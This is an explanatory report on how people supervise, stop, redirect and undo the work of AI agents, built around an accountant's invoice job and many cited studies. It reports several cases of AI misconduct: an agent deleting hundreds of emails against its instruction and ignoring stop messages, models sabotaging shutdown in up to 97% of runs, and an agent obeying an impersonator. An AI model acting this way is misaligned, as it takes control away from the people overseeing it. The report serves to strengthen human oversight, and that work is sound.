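The medians cover only errors that the agents repaired. Many errors are never repaired, so a user who has waited three steps cannot assume that a repair is still coming. The difference between desktop and web tasks is also hard to interpret, because the agents ran on different models and the web traces had no screenshots, which may have made repairs harder to confirm.

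The models tested were older. On the desktop tasks, agents repaired 45.6% of errors with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60.9% with Kimi K2.5 and 65.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The web agent used GPT-5. Current models may well do better, but their remaining errors could be harder to notice.

Duan and colleagues then compared how often the agent finished its task with how many of its errors it repaired. In traces with at least one error, the agent completed 60.0% of tasks when it repaired every error, 18.0% when it repaired only some, and 20.6% when it repaired none. One likely reason that repairing some errors was no better than repairing none is that a partly repaired trace must contain at least two errors, while a trace with no repairs may contain just one. Some errors did not affect the result, since the agent completed some tasks without repairing any.

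These figures are correlations. Agents may both repair more errors and complete more tasks when the tasks are easy. Agents that had repaired one error went on to repair 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of other types. The researchers think the first repair helps with the next, but some types of error are probably easier to repair, which would produce the same pattern.

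Repair can be added to the simple model. If the agent repairs each mistake with probability r before it does any damage, the chance that all n steps end well is

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

Using the two repair rates from the study and 50 steps gives:

| Accuracy per step | No repair | Repairs 32.8% of mistakes | Repairs 54.8% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 71% | 80% |
| 98% | 36% | 51% | 64% |

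Self-repair makes a large difference, but the formula treats all mistakes as equally easy to repair. A click in the wrong field soon produces an odd-looking page, but the 2023 tax guidance looks normal, so r might be close to zero for that mistake.

### Intervening or waiting

Since agents repair some errors within a few steps, a person who interrupts every time will waste effort. Suppose that an unrepaired mistake costs L and an intervention costs c. The agent has a chance r of repairing the mistake by itself in time, and the chance that things turn out right after an intervention is s. Waiting loses (1 − r)L on average, and intervening loses (1 − s)L + c. It is better to intervene when

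(s − r)L > c

Suppose r is 55%, s is 90% and c is 50, the price of a few minutes of the accountant's time. If the mistake is a wrong click that would cost 20 to fix later, intervening saves an average of 7, which is less than c. If the mistake would lead to false letters and cost 2,000, intervening saves an average of 700, so she should stop the agent immediately even though it repairs more than half its errors.

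The chance r depends on both the agent and the time available. A mistake in step 2 may be corrected during many later steps, but a mistake in a letter must be corrected before the agent sends it.

Duan and colleagues built a tool that predicts whether an agent will repair an error, using the task and up to five recent steps. The tool identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent would leave unrepaired, depending on the model that ran the agent. A language model that was simply asked for a prediction identified 44% to 57%. But the researchers told the tool where the error was. An accountant looking at the invoice run would not know this, and finding the error is most of her problem. The researchers also did not intervene on any errors, so the study cannot show that acting on the predictions would have helped.

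### What one replaced action can do

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), also from October, did try interventions. Its agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they compensated customers for late deliveries and handled product recalls. Some tasks included an outdated policy alongside the current one, much like the two versions of the tax guidance.

The software paused before every action it treated as irreversible, such as a refund, a cancellation or an email. A supervisor, another AI model, received the work so far and could allow the action or replace it. It could do this only once per run and could not send the agent instructions, and the agent then continued on its own.

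To measure the effect of the replacement, the software restored the exact state before the action and let the agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with its original action. The difference between the two success rates corresponds to s − r in the formula above. The runs with the original action are needed because a second attempt can succeed by luck. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step without changing anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

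Five supervisors watched 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. The supervisors did not know which were which.

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Gain in success on failing runs | Intervened in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
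| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run and in few successful ones, so they were fairly good at detecting problems. They were less good at fixing them, since none raised the success rate by even half. With five points subtracted for each intervention, the average benefit across all 87 runs was between 18 and 29 points.

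The weakest live supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better in a second test. Models saw a complete failed run, knew that it had failed, and could change one action at any step. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections in this test raised the success rate on the same 62 runs by 45.2 points. In the live test, it tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read something instead of correcting the agent's next action. The agent could read the right document and still make the same mistake later. In the invoice job, for example, it might open the 2026 guidance and not use it.

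The second test also gives some idea of how timing affects a correction. Across 13 models, corrections in the first quarter of a run led to success 66% of the time, those in the third quarter 29%, and those at the last step 90%. The models chose where to act, and they chose the last step mainly when only a final action was missing, so the 90% figure doesn't show that the last step is the best time to intervene.

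How far the damage has spread may matter more. In 12 failures where a refund was missing and an email was missing or incomplete, one correction raised the success rate by an average of 73.5 percentage points. In 13 failures with three or more kinds of wrong result, the gain was only 13.4 points. A tax mistake that has reached the ledger, the letters and the payments looks more like the second group.

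A bad correction can also be worse than none. In one late-delivery case, seven of the 13 models rewrote the email at the end, and the agent then succeeded in all five attempts. Another model changed the refund amount one step earlier, and the agent then failed every time. Without that change, it would have succeeded in three of five attempts.

All the supervisors were AI models, so the results don't show what an accountant would achieve. The agents ran on small models, one of which produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred when the same agent tried again and that it rarely recovered from without help. This selection makes intervention look better relative to waiting than it would for the ordinary errors that Duan and colleagues collected.

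### Mistakes that raise no alarm

Agents probably repair silent mistakes less often than visible ones, because an error message gives them something to react to. These studies do not settle the question, and Duan and colleagues did not sort errors by whether the agent received any sign of trouble. Agents repaired 725 errors, including 172 where they gave no visible sign of recognising a problem.

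Serval's wrong count persisted in all 20 runs, which fits the idea that mistakes last when they cause no visible failure. But there was no comparison test in which the wrong count did cause one, and nothing in particular prompted the small model to recount.

A silent mistake may also become visible as it spreads. By step 4, the invoice agent has 38 suppliers who all appear to have charged the wrong tax in the same way. A careful accountant would doubt the rule before she doubted 38 suppliers, and a capable agent might do the same. A direct test could give agents the same outdated document in two versions of a task, one where it later causes an error message and one where the task runs without any. The test would count how often agents go back to the document in each version.

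Until the accountant has such evidence for her own agent, she has little reason to rely on it to fix a silent mistake. The team could instead make this mistake easier to notice, for example by adding a rule to the surrounding software that pauses the job before step 5 if more than ten suppliers seem to have made the same error.

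## Agreeing the steps before work begins

A rule that pauses the job before step 5 would limit the damage from the old tax guidance. The accountant could also have kept that file out of the job altogether by agreeing some of the steps before the agent started.

She could do this with a fixed workflow, an editable plan or a shared plan. With an editable plan, the agent proposes the steps and she changes them before it starts. With a shared plan, she and the agent also divide the steps between them, so she might choose the tax guidance herself and leave the agent to extract the figures.

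| | Fixed workflow | Editable plan | Shared plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the steps | The people who design the workflow | The agent proposes them; the user edits and accepts them | The agent proposes them; the user edits them and decides who does each one |
| What can change later | Only what the designers provided for; anything else needs a new version | The agent can propose a new plan for the user to approve | The user can edit, repeat or take over steps as results come in |
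| What someone must know in advance | The designers must know the procedure and its likely exceptions | The user must know enough to spot a wrong or missing step | The user must know which steps need her own judgement |

### Starting with a fixed workflow

Bulycheva and Schmedders advise firms in finance and law to design a process as if no AI existed, then add a model only where a step depends on understanding language. In one of their examples, a banker preparing for a client meeting needs a briefing with the history of past deals, the bank's current exposure to the client, recent news and the names of colleagues with relevant expertise. People decide beforehand which systems the software searches, in what order and with which permissions. A model then translates the banker's question into a database query and drafts the briefing from the results.

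Agreeing the steps in advance helps protect confidentiality, because an agent that picks its own sources often needs access to a wide range of systems, while a workflow needs access only to the ones on its list. Costs are also easier to predict, since a single request to an agent may trigger hundreds of paid model calls. The bank can also explain to a regulator how it prepares its briefings without reconstructing what an agent did for each client.

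The article gives no measurements showing that workflows produce better results, and a model inside a workflow can still misread a contract. A workflow also repeats its designers' mistakes every time it runs until somebody notices them.

The main drawback of a fixed workflow appears when a case doesn't fit it. Suppose a workflow contains the step "find the supplier's contract", and one supplier has two valid contracts. The software might use whichever contract it finds first, stop with an error or pass the invoice to a person, depending on how the designers wrote that step. Bulycheva and Schmedders recommend deciding in advance what happens when a model is uncertain or fails, but this helps only if the software treats finding two contracts as a reason for uncertainty.

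Passing the invoice to a person is probably the best of these results. This is a small burden for three invoices out of 200, but if it happens with 60, the workflow saves much less time and someone has to redesign it. An agent could instead read both contracts and work out which one applied.

Bulycheva and Schmedders do accept agents within narrow limits, such as an airline's agent that can rebook a delayed passenger or process a refund. Their case for starting with workflows is strongest for work that a team repeats often enough to know the usual exceptions. It fits monthly invoices better than a one-off fraud investigation, in which nobody can write down the later steps before seeing the results of the earlier ones.

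### Editing the agent's plan

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft system from the trace studies, also lets users edit its plans. If a request is unclear, the system first asks a question. It then lists the steps in ordinary language, and the user can rewrite them, ask for changes by message or request a new plan. The agent starts only when the user accepts the plan. If it later needs a different plan, it must ask for approval again.

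Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, expected that agreeing the plan first would catch misunderstandings before the agent spent minutes or hours on the wrong work. They also wanted users to be able to add their own knowledge to the plan. In their example, a user asks the agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, but if the user believes that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger, they can change that step. The accountant could specify the 2026 tax guidance in the same way, as long as she realised that the agent might find another version.

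The researchers tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The system completed 30.3% of the tasks by itself, 42.6% with a user simulated by a stronger model, and 51.9% with a simulated user that had extra information about each task, including a plan written by a person.

These figures don't show how much the planning helped, because the simulated users also answered questions during the work and supplied a final answer when Magentic-UI had none. The better-informed user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. It also had a written solution to work from, and an accountant who already had one would need an agent much less.

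Mozannar and colleagues also observed 12 people using the system, apparently in the same sessions that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later analysed for missed errors. Seven edited plans before the work started, usually to add personal preferences. Four found that the agent followed its plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it did not take up their changes. Five complained that the plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step. One participant said they were lenient with the plans because they did not yet clearly understand how the system worked. A new user in an accounts team would have the same difficulty, because she wouldn't know which lines the agent was likely to get wrong.

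### Does editing improve the result?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the best test of plan editing. The analysis covers 248 people, recruited online, who used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. About half could edit the assistant's plan, and the rest had to use it as written. Within each group, about half could check and correct every action, while the others let the assistant carry out the plan alone. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

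| | Agent acts alone | User checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan, unedited | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

Editing the agent's plan made no statistically significant difference overall, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In a task with two currency exchanges, the agent's plan put both into one step, although the software could carry out only one action per step. Nobody who had to use that plan unchanged got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. In a task about setting alarms, the original plan was already correct, and the success rate was 89% to 95% without editing and 75% to 82% with it. Editing also lowered the average quality of all three plans that were good to begin with.

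He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan. They counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in all four groups, whether or not people could edit the plans. Three of the six original plans were good and three were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 50%. Among participants who could not edit, between 79% and 97% trusted the flawed plans, depending on the task.

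The researchers suspect the plans were convincing because they were orderly and covered most of what the user asked for. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Editing the plans also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and it lowered people's confidence in the plans without helping them tell good plans from bad ones.

An accountant might do better, since she knows more about invoices than these participants knew about the assistant. Some of their edits may have reduced quality only because they broke the rule of one action per step. Participants also could not revise the plan once the work had started. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the paper appeared. Newer models probably write better plans, but also more convincing ones, so the problem with trust may remain.

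No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with a newer agent. The closest later study is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think about something before they can continue. The study's 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

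The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Combining them with the what-if questions brought no clear advantage and may have been harmful. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a firm that chose a design by staff preference could easily pick the less effective one. It is uncertain whether the result applies to accounting, where recognising an assumption may require specialist knowledge.

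### Dividing the steps

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor in which researchers share a plan with an agent. The agent proposes several plans for answering a research question, and the user picks one, edits it like any other list and assigns each step to herself or the agent. The agent waits when it reaches one of her steps. She can also run the agent's steps one at a time and correct each result before the next step uses it, for instance by removing irrelevant papers from a search.

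In a lab study, 16 researchers used Cocoa for one task from their own projects and an ordinary chat window, running the same agent, for another. They gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it, compared with 3 for the chat. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, participants spent less of the session just looking at results (34%, compared with 54% in the chat) and more of it correcting them. They edited about a third of the 86 steps in their plans.

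Most participants in the lab assigned every step to the agent, some because they were curious about what it could do and others because they felt short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, such as reading important papers closely or deciding what was new about a project. Perhaps people need some experience with an agent before they know what to leave to it, although seven volunteers are weak evidence.

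The study measured whether people felt in control but not whether their research was better. Its comparison with a chat window also can't separate the benefit of dividing the steps from the benefit of having any editable plan.

A shared plan has one clear advantage over an editable one for the accountant. If she chooses the tax guidance herself, she won't accept the wrong version just because it looked plausible in the agent's plan.

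### A plan for the invoices

The seven-step plan for the invoice job left out most of what the accountant needed to review. A more useful version could still fit on a page:

| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Sources | Tax rules: the 2026 guidance, which the accountant has checked on the tax authority's website. Prices: signed contracts in the contracts folder. |
| Agent's steps | Extract the figures. Match each invoice to the supplier's contract. List the differences. Correct the ledger. Draft letters and a payment list. |
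| Accountant's steps | Choose the tax guidance. Review the corrected ledger and the letters. Approve the payments. |
| Decision rules | A difference counts as an error if the tax departs from the 2026 rule or the price departs from the contract. |
| Assumptions | The 2026 guidance covers the dates of all 200 invoices. |
| Irreversible steps | Sending letters and releasing payments. The agent does neither without approval. |
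| Return to the accountant if | A contract is missing, a total is illegible, a payment exceeds 20,000, or more than ten suppliers seem to have made the same error. |

This plan would have prevented the original mistake, because the accountant picks the guidance. It also leaves her with only three steps of her own.

A supplier might have two valid contracts, an earlier one at 10 per box and a later one at 9. If it sends an invoice for 1,000 boxes at 10 each, the total of 10,000 is correct under the earlier contract but 1,000 too high under the later one.

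None of the conditions for returning to the accountant applies. Both contracts are in the right folder, the total is legible, the payment is below the limit and only one supplier is involved. The agent can therefore use either contract without departing from the plan. If it uses the later one, it will lower the amount in the ledger and draft a letter of complaint to the supplier. The accountant will see the letter before it goes out, but she may well approve it because it will quote a genuine contract and a correct price.

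The plan failed because it referred to "the supplier's contract" as if there were only one, and nobody listed that assumption. The accountant might have found it by asking what would have to be true for the matching step to work, a question like those in the study by Ghosh and colleagues.

She could add a condition about suppliers with two contracts, but it would be more useful to have the agent return to her whenever two documents both seem to apply and would lead to different results. This would cover a second price list, and would have covered the two versions of the tax guidance. The matching step also has to change so that the agent looks for every contract in force on the invoice date, because if it stops after finding one, it will miss any others.

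### Showing what changed

Suppose the agent follows the new condition and returns with both contracts. The accountant reads them and finds that the lower price applies only to deliveries to the northern warehouse. She tells the agent to choose contracts by delivery address. By then it has already matched 64 invoices. It could show her the change like this:

| | Approved plan | Proposed plan |
|---|---|---|
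| Matching | Find every contract in force on the invoice date. | Find every contract in force on the invoice date. **If there are several, use the one that covers the delivery address.** |
| Work already done | 64 invoices matched | **Check the delivery address on any of the 64 whose supplier has several contracts.** |
| All other lines | | No change |

If the agent presented the whole plan again, the accountant would have to find the new sentence among lines she had already approved, and she would probably skim them.

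The accountant could also miss changes she had not asked for. After a user edits a plan in Magentic-UI, the agent writes an updated version. In Cocoa, a major edit to one step can make the software replace every later step. If the payment limit disappeared during such a revision, nothing in the new plan would show it, and she would have to remember that the limit had been there. Ordinary software should compare the two versions and list the differences, because an agent's summary of its own changes might leave one out.

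Three of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted changes to the plan to be more visible. Three also found it excessive to approve a new plan when they had just requested the change themselves. Comparing the new plan with the old one could help with both complaints. If the only difference is the change an accountant typed, she does not need to approve it again. If there are other differences, the software can prompt her to approve those.

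The team should also keep the old plan. Some users of Cocoa wanted to keep steps that the software had replaced because the results were still useful. The accountant has another reason to keep the old plan. The agent matched the first 64 invoices under it, and somebody may later ask why it treated them differently from the rest.

### When the agent does not carry out the plan correctly

An agent can fail to carry out even a good plan correctly. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the agent produced a wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan received the highest quality rating, or about a third. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. In almost all the others, it produced no action that the software could carry out.

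One task was to plan a trip to Japan. The original plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the user's instructions. Only 3% to 6% of the results were correct when the agent carried out the plan alone, compared with 22% to 23% when users could check each action. Current agents should do far better on a task like this, but an accountant still can't tell from an approved step such as "use the 2026 guidance" whether the agent read the right rate from it.

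Magentic-UI's progress bar advances when the agent judges that a step is finished. It would look the same whether the agent had opened both of the supplier's contracts or only one. To check the step that matches invoices to contracts, the accountant needs a log of which contracts the agent found and opened for each invoice.

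## Stopping and redirecting an agent while it works

Suppose the accounts team never wrote that detailed plan, and the agent started from the original request. Partway through step 4, the accountant looks at the log and sees that the agent is judging invoices by the old 2023 tax guidance. It has not yet changed the ledger or contacted any suppliers. She wants it to stop using that guidance, keep the work that doesn't depend on it and carry on. A stop button does only part of this, and it may not stop everything the agent is doing.

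### Four ways to intervene

An accountant can pause an agent's work and let it continue later, unchanged, or end the work by stopping the agent. She can also redirect the agent by changing its goal, plan or next step without making it start again. In a takeover, she does part of the work herself, such as choosing the tax guidance, while the agent waits.

When a professional intervenes, the agent may have requested actions that haven't started, tools that are still running, and parts of the job that it has handed to other agents. The software has to deal with all three.

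| | Actions not yet begun | Tools already running | Other agents it started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hold them | Let short ones finish; show her the rest | Pause them too |
| Stop | Cancel them and close any open approval prompts | End them and report what they had already done | Stop them too |
| Redirect | Hold them, then cancel those that depend on the mistake | End those that depend on the mistake | Pass on the correction, or stop them |
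| Take over | Hold them until she hands back control | Finish or end them before she begins | Keep them away from the files she is using |

Open approval prompts are easy to forget. If one stays open after an accountant stops a job, a colleague could still approve a payment for that job an hour later.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) says that a stop must, among other things, withdraw these prompts and tell the model what really happened. The software it tested failed to do the second. When a user interrupted a 30-second command, the software immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished in all three attempts. If the command had been correcting the ledger, the accountant would have believed that the job was half done when it was complete.

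*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found similar gaps in six widely used frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents. Five of them can ask a person for approval before an action, but in all five, a second action requested in the same step could go ahead while the person was still deciding about the first. For example, an agent might send a supplier a letter about a payment while the payment was still awaiting approval, and refusing the payment would not bring the letter back. In all six frameworks, some actions also took effect after the software had reported the run cancelled.

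These tests show what can happen, but not how often it does. Khan wrote ten tasks to make such combinations possible, and GPT-4o requested a combination in 14% of runs. Several other models did so less often. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time.

A team can test its stop button by counting the actions an agent takes after a stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) proposes measuring this separately from whether the agent's final message acknowledges the stop, since an agent could acknowledge a stop and keep working, or stop without acknowledging it.

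### Correcting the tax rule at step 4

Suppose the agent has judged 120 of the 200 invoices when the accountant notices the old rule. A good redirection would go like this:

1. The software halts the agent at a safe point. Here, the agent can finish the invoice it is judging. During step 5, it should finish the current ledger entry so that it doesn't leave half a correction behind.
2. The software shows her the current state: 120 invoices judged, 80 to go, no ledger entries changed, no letters sent, and the 2023 guidance as the source for tax.
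3. She gives the correction, which is to use the 2026 guidance for every invoice.
4. The software marks the work that depended on the old guidance, namely the tax judgement on each of the 120 invoices. The extracted figures, contract matches and price differences stay as they are.
5. The agent repeats those 120 tax judgements, then continues with the other 80 invoices.

The new rule affects 40 of the 200 invoices, so perhaps 24 of the 120 judgements will need to change. The agent could try to pick those out, but repeating all 120 takes little work and doesn't require knowing exactly where the two versions differ.

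The software can mark the dependent work only if the log records which source the agent used for each judgement. Otherwise the accountant has to trust the agent's report of which sources it used, or have it repeat all of step 4.

She could also go back to step 1, change the choice of file and rerun the agent from there. This would remove the old rule from the agent's memory, but the agent would have to extract and match all the figures again. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues note in *AgentGUI* (2026) that AGDebugger, a research tool for teams of agents, lets users edit earlier messages and reset the agents.

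Resuming can also repeat actions in the outside world. In the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, one of the frameworks that Khan tested, an interrupted step starts again from its beginning when the run resumes. If the agent had sent the supplier a letter and then asked for approval within the same step, resuming would send the letter again. Three other frameworks avoided this by keeping a record of completed work.

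If the agent continues from where it is, the old rule stays in its memory and may still affect what it does. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents 60% of the way through web tasks with information needed to complete them. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the route form and reported times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it changed the form and recalculated the route before answering. The invoice agent could fail similarly if it said it would use the 2026 guidance but left the 120 old judgements in place.

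Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed about 55% of tasks after the user added a requirement. It is hard to tell how many of the failures came from the interruption, because the comparison runs did not include the extra information and some tasks may have been too difficult. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Corrections may also work less well if they arrive while the model is still reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, changed maths and programming problems partway through and found that accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late. Adding a short prompt fixed this on the easier maths problems and reduced the drop on harder ones. The tests mainly used models that anyone can download, because commercial services do not let users insert text during reasoning. Still, it seems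 sensible to let the model finish its current reasoning, block whatever action it requests next, and then give it the correction.

### Why yes or no is often too narrow

Now suppose nobody notices the problem until step 5, when the agent asks permission to change the tax on a correct invoice to the 2023 amount. The accountant could respond in four ways.

| Response | This entry | Other invoices under the changed rule |
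|---|---|---|
| Approve the action | Becomes wrong | The agent continues with the old rule |
| Refuse it | Stays right | The agent may propose the same kind of change again |
| Edit it | Gets the amount she types | The agent may not work out why she changed it |
| Offer an alternative: "Use the 2026 guidance for all invoices" | Stays right if the agent applies the guidance properly | Come out right on the same condition |

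Refusing is enough if the action should not happen at all, such as sending a letter to the wrong supplier. Editing suits an isolated mistake, such as a misread total, because it lets the accountant control the exact result. If the agent is following a wrong rule, she needs to suggest an alternative and then check that the agent has understood it.

A professional's correction often includes what to do instead, which cases it applies to and which earlier work needs another look. She can't express any of this with a yes or no, and a refusal may even mislead the agent. After a refusal, *Agentao* (2026), software for running agents, sends the model an instruction not to attempt the same action by other means. That makes sense for the letter to the wrong supplier, but for the tax entry, the accountant wants the agent to complete the work another way, by using the right guidance.

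An approval prompt could let the user write a correction and choose its scope, such as "this invoice", "this supplier" or "all invoices". It should also let the user choose whether the agent rechecks work it has already done.

### Two places to type a correction

AgentGUI, a free program released in July 2026, lets users watch and steer several agents at once. Users can interrupt an agent's current turn and redirect it by sending it a message. If they change the task definition instead, the agent reviews the change only after the current turn ends.

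If an accountant sees an agent making mistakes while it corrects ledger entries, she should send it a message first, because editing the task definition could be too late to prevent the remaining mistakes in that turn. She should probably edit the task definition as well, so that the correction is not recorded only in a long conversation.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether AgentGUI helps people understand what an agent has done. Eight participants answered questions about recorded runs, using AgentGUI for one run and an existing interface for another. They answered faster with AgentGUI (an average of 90 seconds per question, versus 145) and more accurately (93% correct, versus 80%). The participants did not steer a live agent; the researchers propose studying that in future work.

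AgentGUI also includes an automatic manager, a model that checks the work of idle agents and sends them back to work with comments. In one test, this raised task completion from 44% to 78% for a small model and from 92% to 98% for a larger one. But the score depended only on whether the required files existed, so a ledger with 40 wrong entries would have counted as complete.

### Whether people can follow work in progress

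The accountant can redirect the agent only if she notices the problem. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (October 2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues studied what people do while an agent works for up to a few minutes. They first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents regularly. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One had stopped an agent after seeing it "looking at the wrong folder", which is almost exactly what the accountant needs to do. But participants mostly found the traces illegible, and one said they often missed the end of a run even when they were watching for it.

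The researchers then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's own chat. While the agent works, Sidecar lists choices that the user's instructions left open, suggests ideas and answers questions. It cannot change the agent's work by itself. Sixteen people each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web tools. The median wait was a little over a minute.

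| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Felt involved in the agent's work (median rating, 1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Felt they understood the agent's work during the wait | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Noticed decisions by the agent that they had not requested | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Participants felt more involved with Sidecar and found the work more demanding. The differences in understanding and in noticing choices were not statistically significant (p = 0.268 and p = 0.242), but with only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. People can also stay on the page and feel involved without following the work, and the understanding ratings measure only how well participants thought they understood it.

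The interviews afterwards provide better evidence. Six participants described discovering unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted something else and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same participant had not understood what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared.

People can therefore catch some choices in time if the software highlights them. The study did not measure how many unwanted decisions participants missed. Recognising an unwanted game takes less knowledge than recognising an outdated tax rule. One designer dismissed Sidecar's points about an algorithm because she had left that part to the agent, and an accountant might dismiss a note about file versions for the same reason. The participants had little at stake, and several mentioned the tool's novelty.

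### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs work on AI alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described on X how OpenClaw, an agent running on a computer at her home or office, had deleted her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer. In a screenshot quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

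Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the setup had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but that the agent lost the original instruction in the real inbox. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believed that the larger inbox had triggered compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of the agent's record with a summary because the record has become too long for the model. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer receives it. A small test inbox might never trigger compaction, so weeks of success there would be little evidence that the agent would keep the instruction in the real one.

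These reports rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and they disagree about the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Yue attributes the incident to compaction, but the reports cite no technical investigation. The agent wrote "I violated it" about her rule, but a model can produce an apology like that just because the user has complained.

Experiments make her explanation plausible. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran 1,323 tests on seven models. The agents never broke a rule while it was visible, but they broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. The rate was 38% when the summary left the rule out and zero when it kept the rule. The effect was about eight times as large for an organisation's own policies as for general safety rules, so a policy such as "no letters without approval" is more at risk. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026)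 adds that many instructions in real sessions exist only in the conversation, so the agent cannot look them up elsewhere.

Chen eliminated the violations, though not in every situation tested, by having the software keep the rule's exact wording through each compaction. This could have preserved Yue's first instruction, but it would not necessarily have made the agent obey her later messages, because a stop message is still only text that the model has to act on.

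### What the software has to enforce

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains why a stop should not depend on the model's cooperation. The software around the model carries out every action, so whoever controls that software can halt the agent by withdrawing a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even with explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. The scenarios were artificial, and Perez warns that they do not show that such behaviour is common. An agent can cause the damage seen in Yue's case by losing an instruction, even if it does not resist being stopped.

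For the invoice job, the team could back up its instructions like this:

| Instruction to the agent | What the software can enforce |
|---|---|
| "Don't send letters without approval" | The agent can only save drafts; another program sends them once the accountant approves |
| "Wait while I decide" | Every action that changes something passes through one gate, which holds them all while a decision is open |
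| "Stop when I tell you" | A stop button, which also works from her phone, blocks new actions, ends running tools and other agents, and withdraws access to the ledger and the bank |
| "Use the 2026 guidance" | The agent cannot open the 2023 file, and the rule stays word for word in every summary |

Khan built a gate of this kind, and it blocked every violation he had measured while adding about a millisecond to each change. The gate works only if every action passes through it, so an agent with a second email account could still send the letters.

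The system also has to check who is giving the order to stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger, who had changed his display name to match the owner's, told it to. Similarly, the invoice agent should not treat "stop processing this invoice" in a supplier's email as an order from the accountant.

The team can enforce the last instruction in the table only in part, since the agent could still misread the 2026 guidance.

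## Undoing completed steps

Stopping the agent doesn't help if the accountant discovers the old tax rule a week after step 7. By then the 40 wrong entries are in the ledger, and the 38 false complaints and 40 wrong payments have gone out. She can completely remove some of these effects but can only try to make up for others.

### What the team can take back

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the person or agent restoring it must not need anyone else's help, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change.

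An action that meets all three conditions is reversible. If an action fails any of them, the team may still be able to compensate with a further action that leaves things in an acceptable state, with known drawbacks. A payment, for example, fails the second condition because only the supplier can send the money back.

| Action | Can the team undo it? | What the team can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
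| Draft a letter | Yes | Delete the draft | Nothing |
| Correct the ledger | Yes, until someone relies on the figures | Post an entry that cancels the correction | Both entries, as a record of what happened |
| Send a letter to a supplier | No, but it can compensate | Withdraw the complaint and apologise | The supplier has read it |
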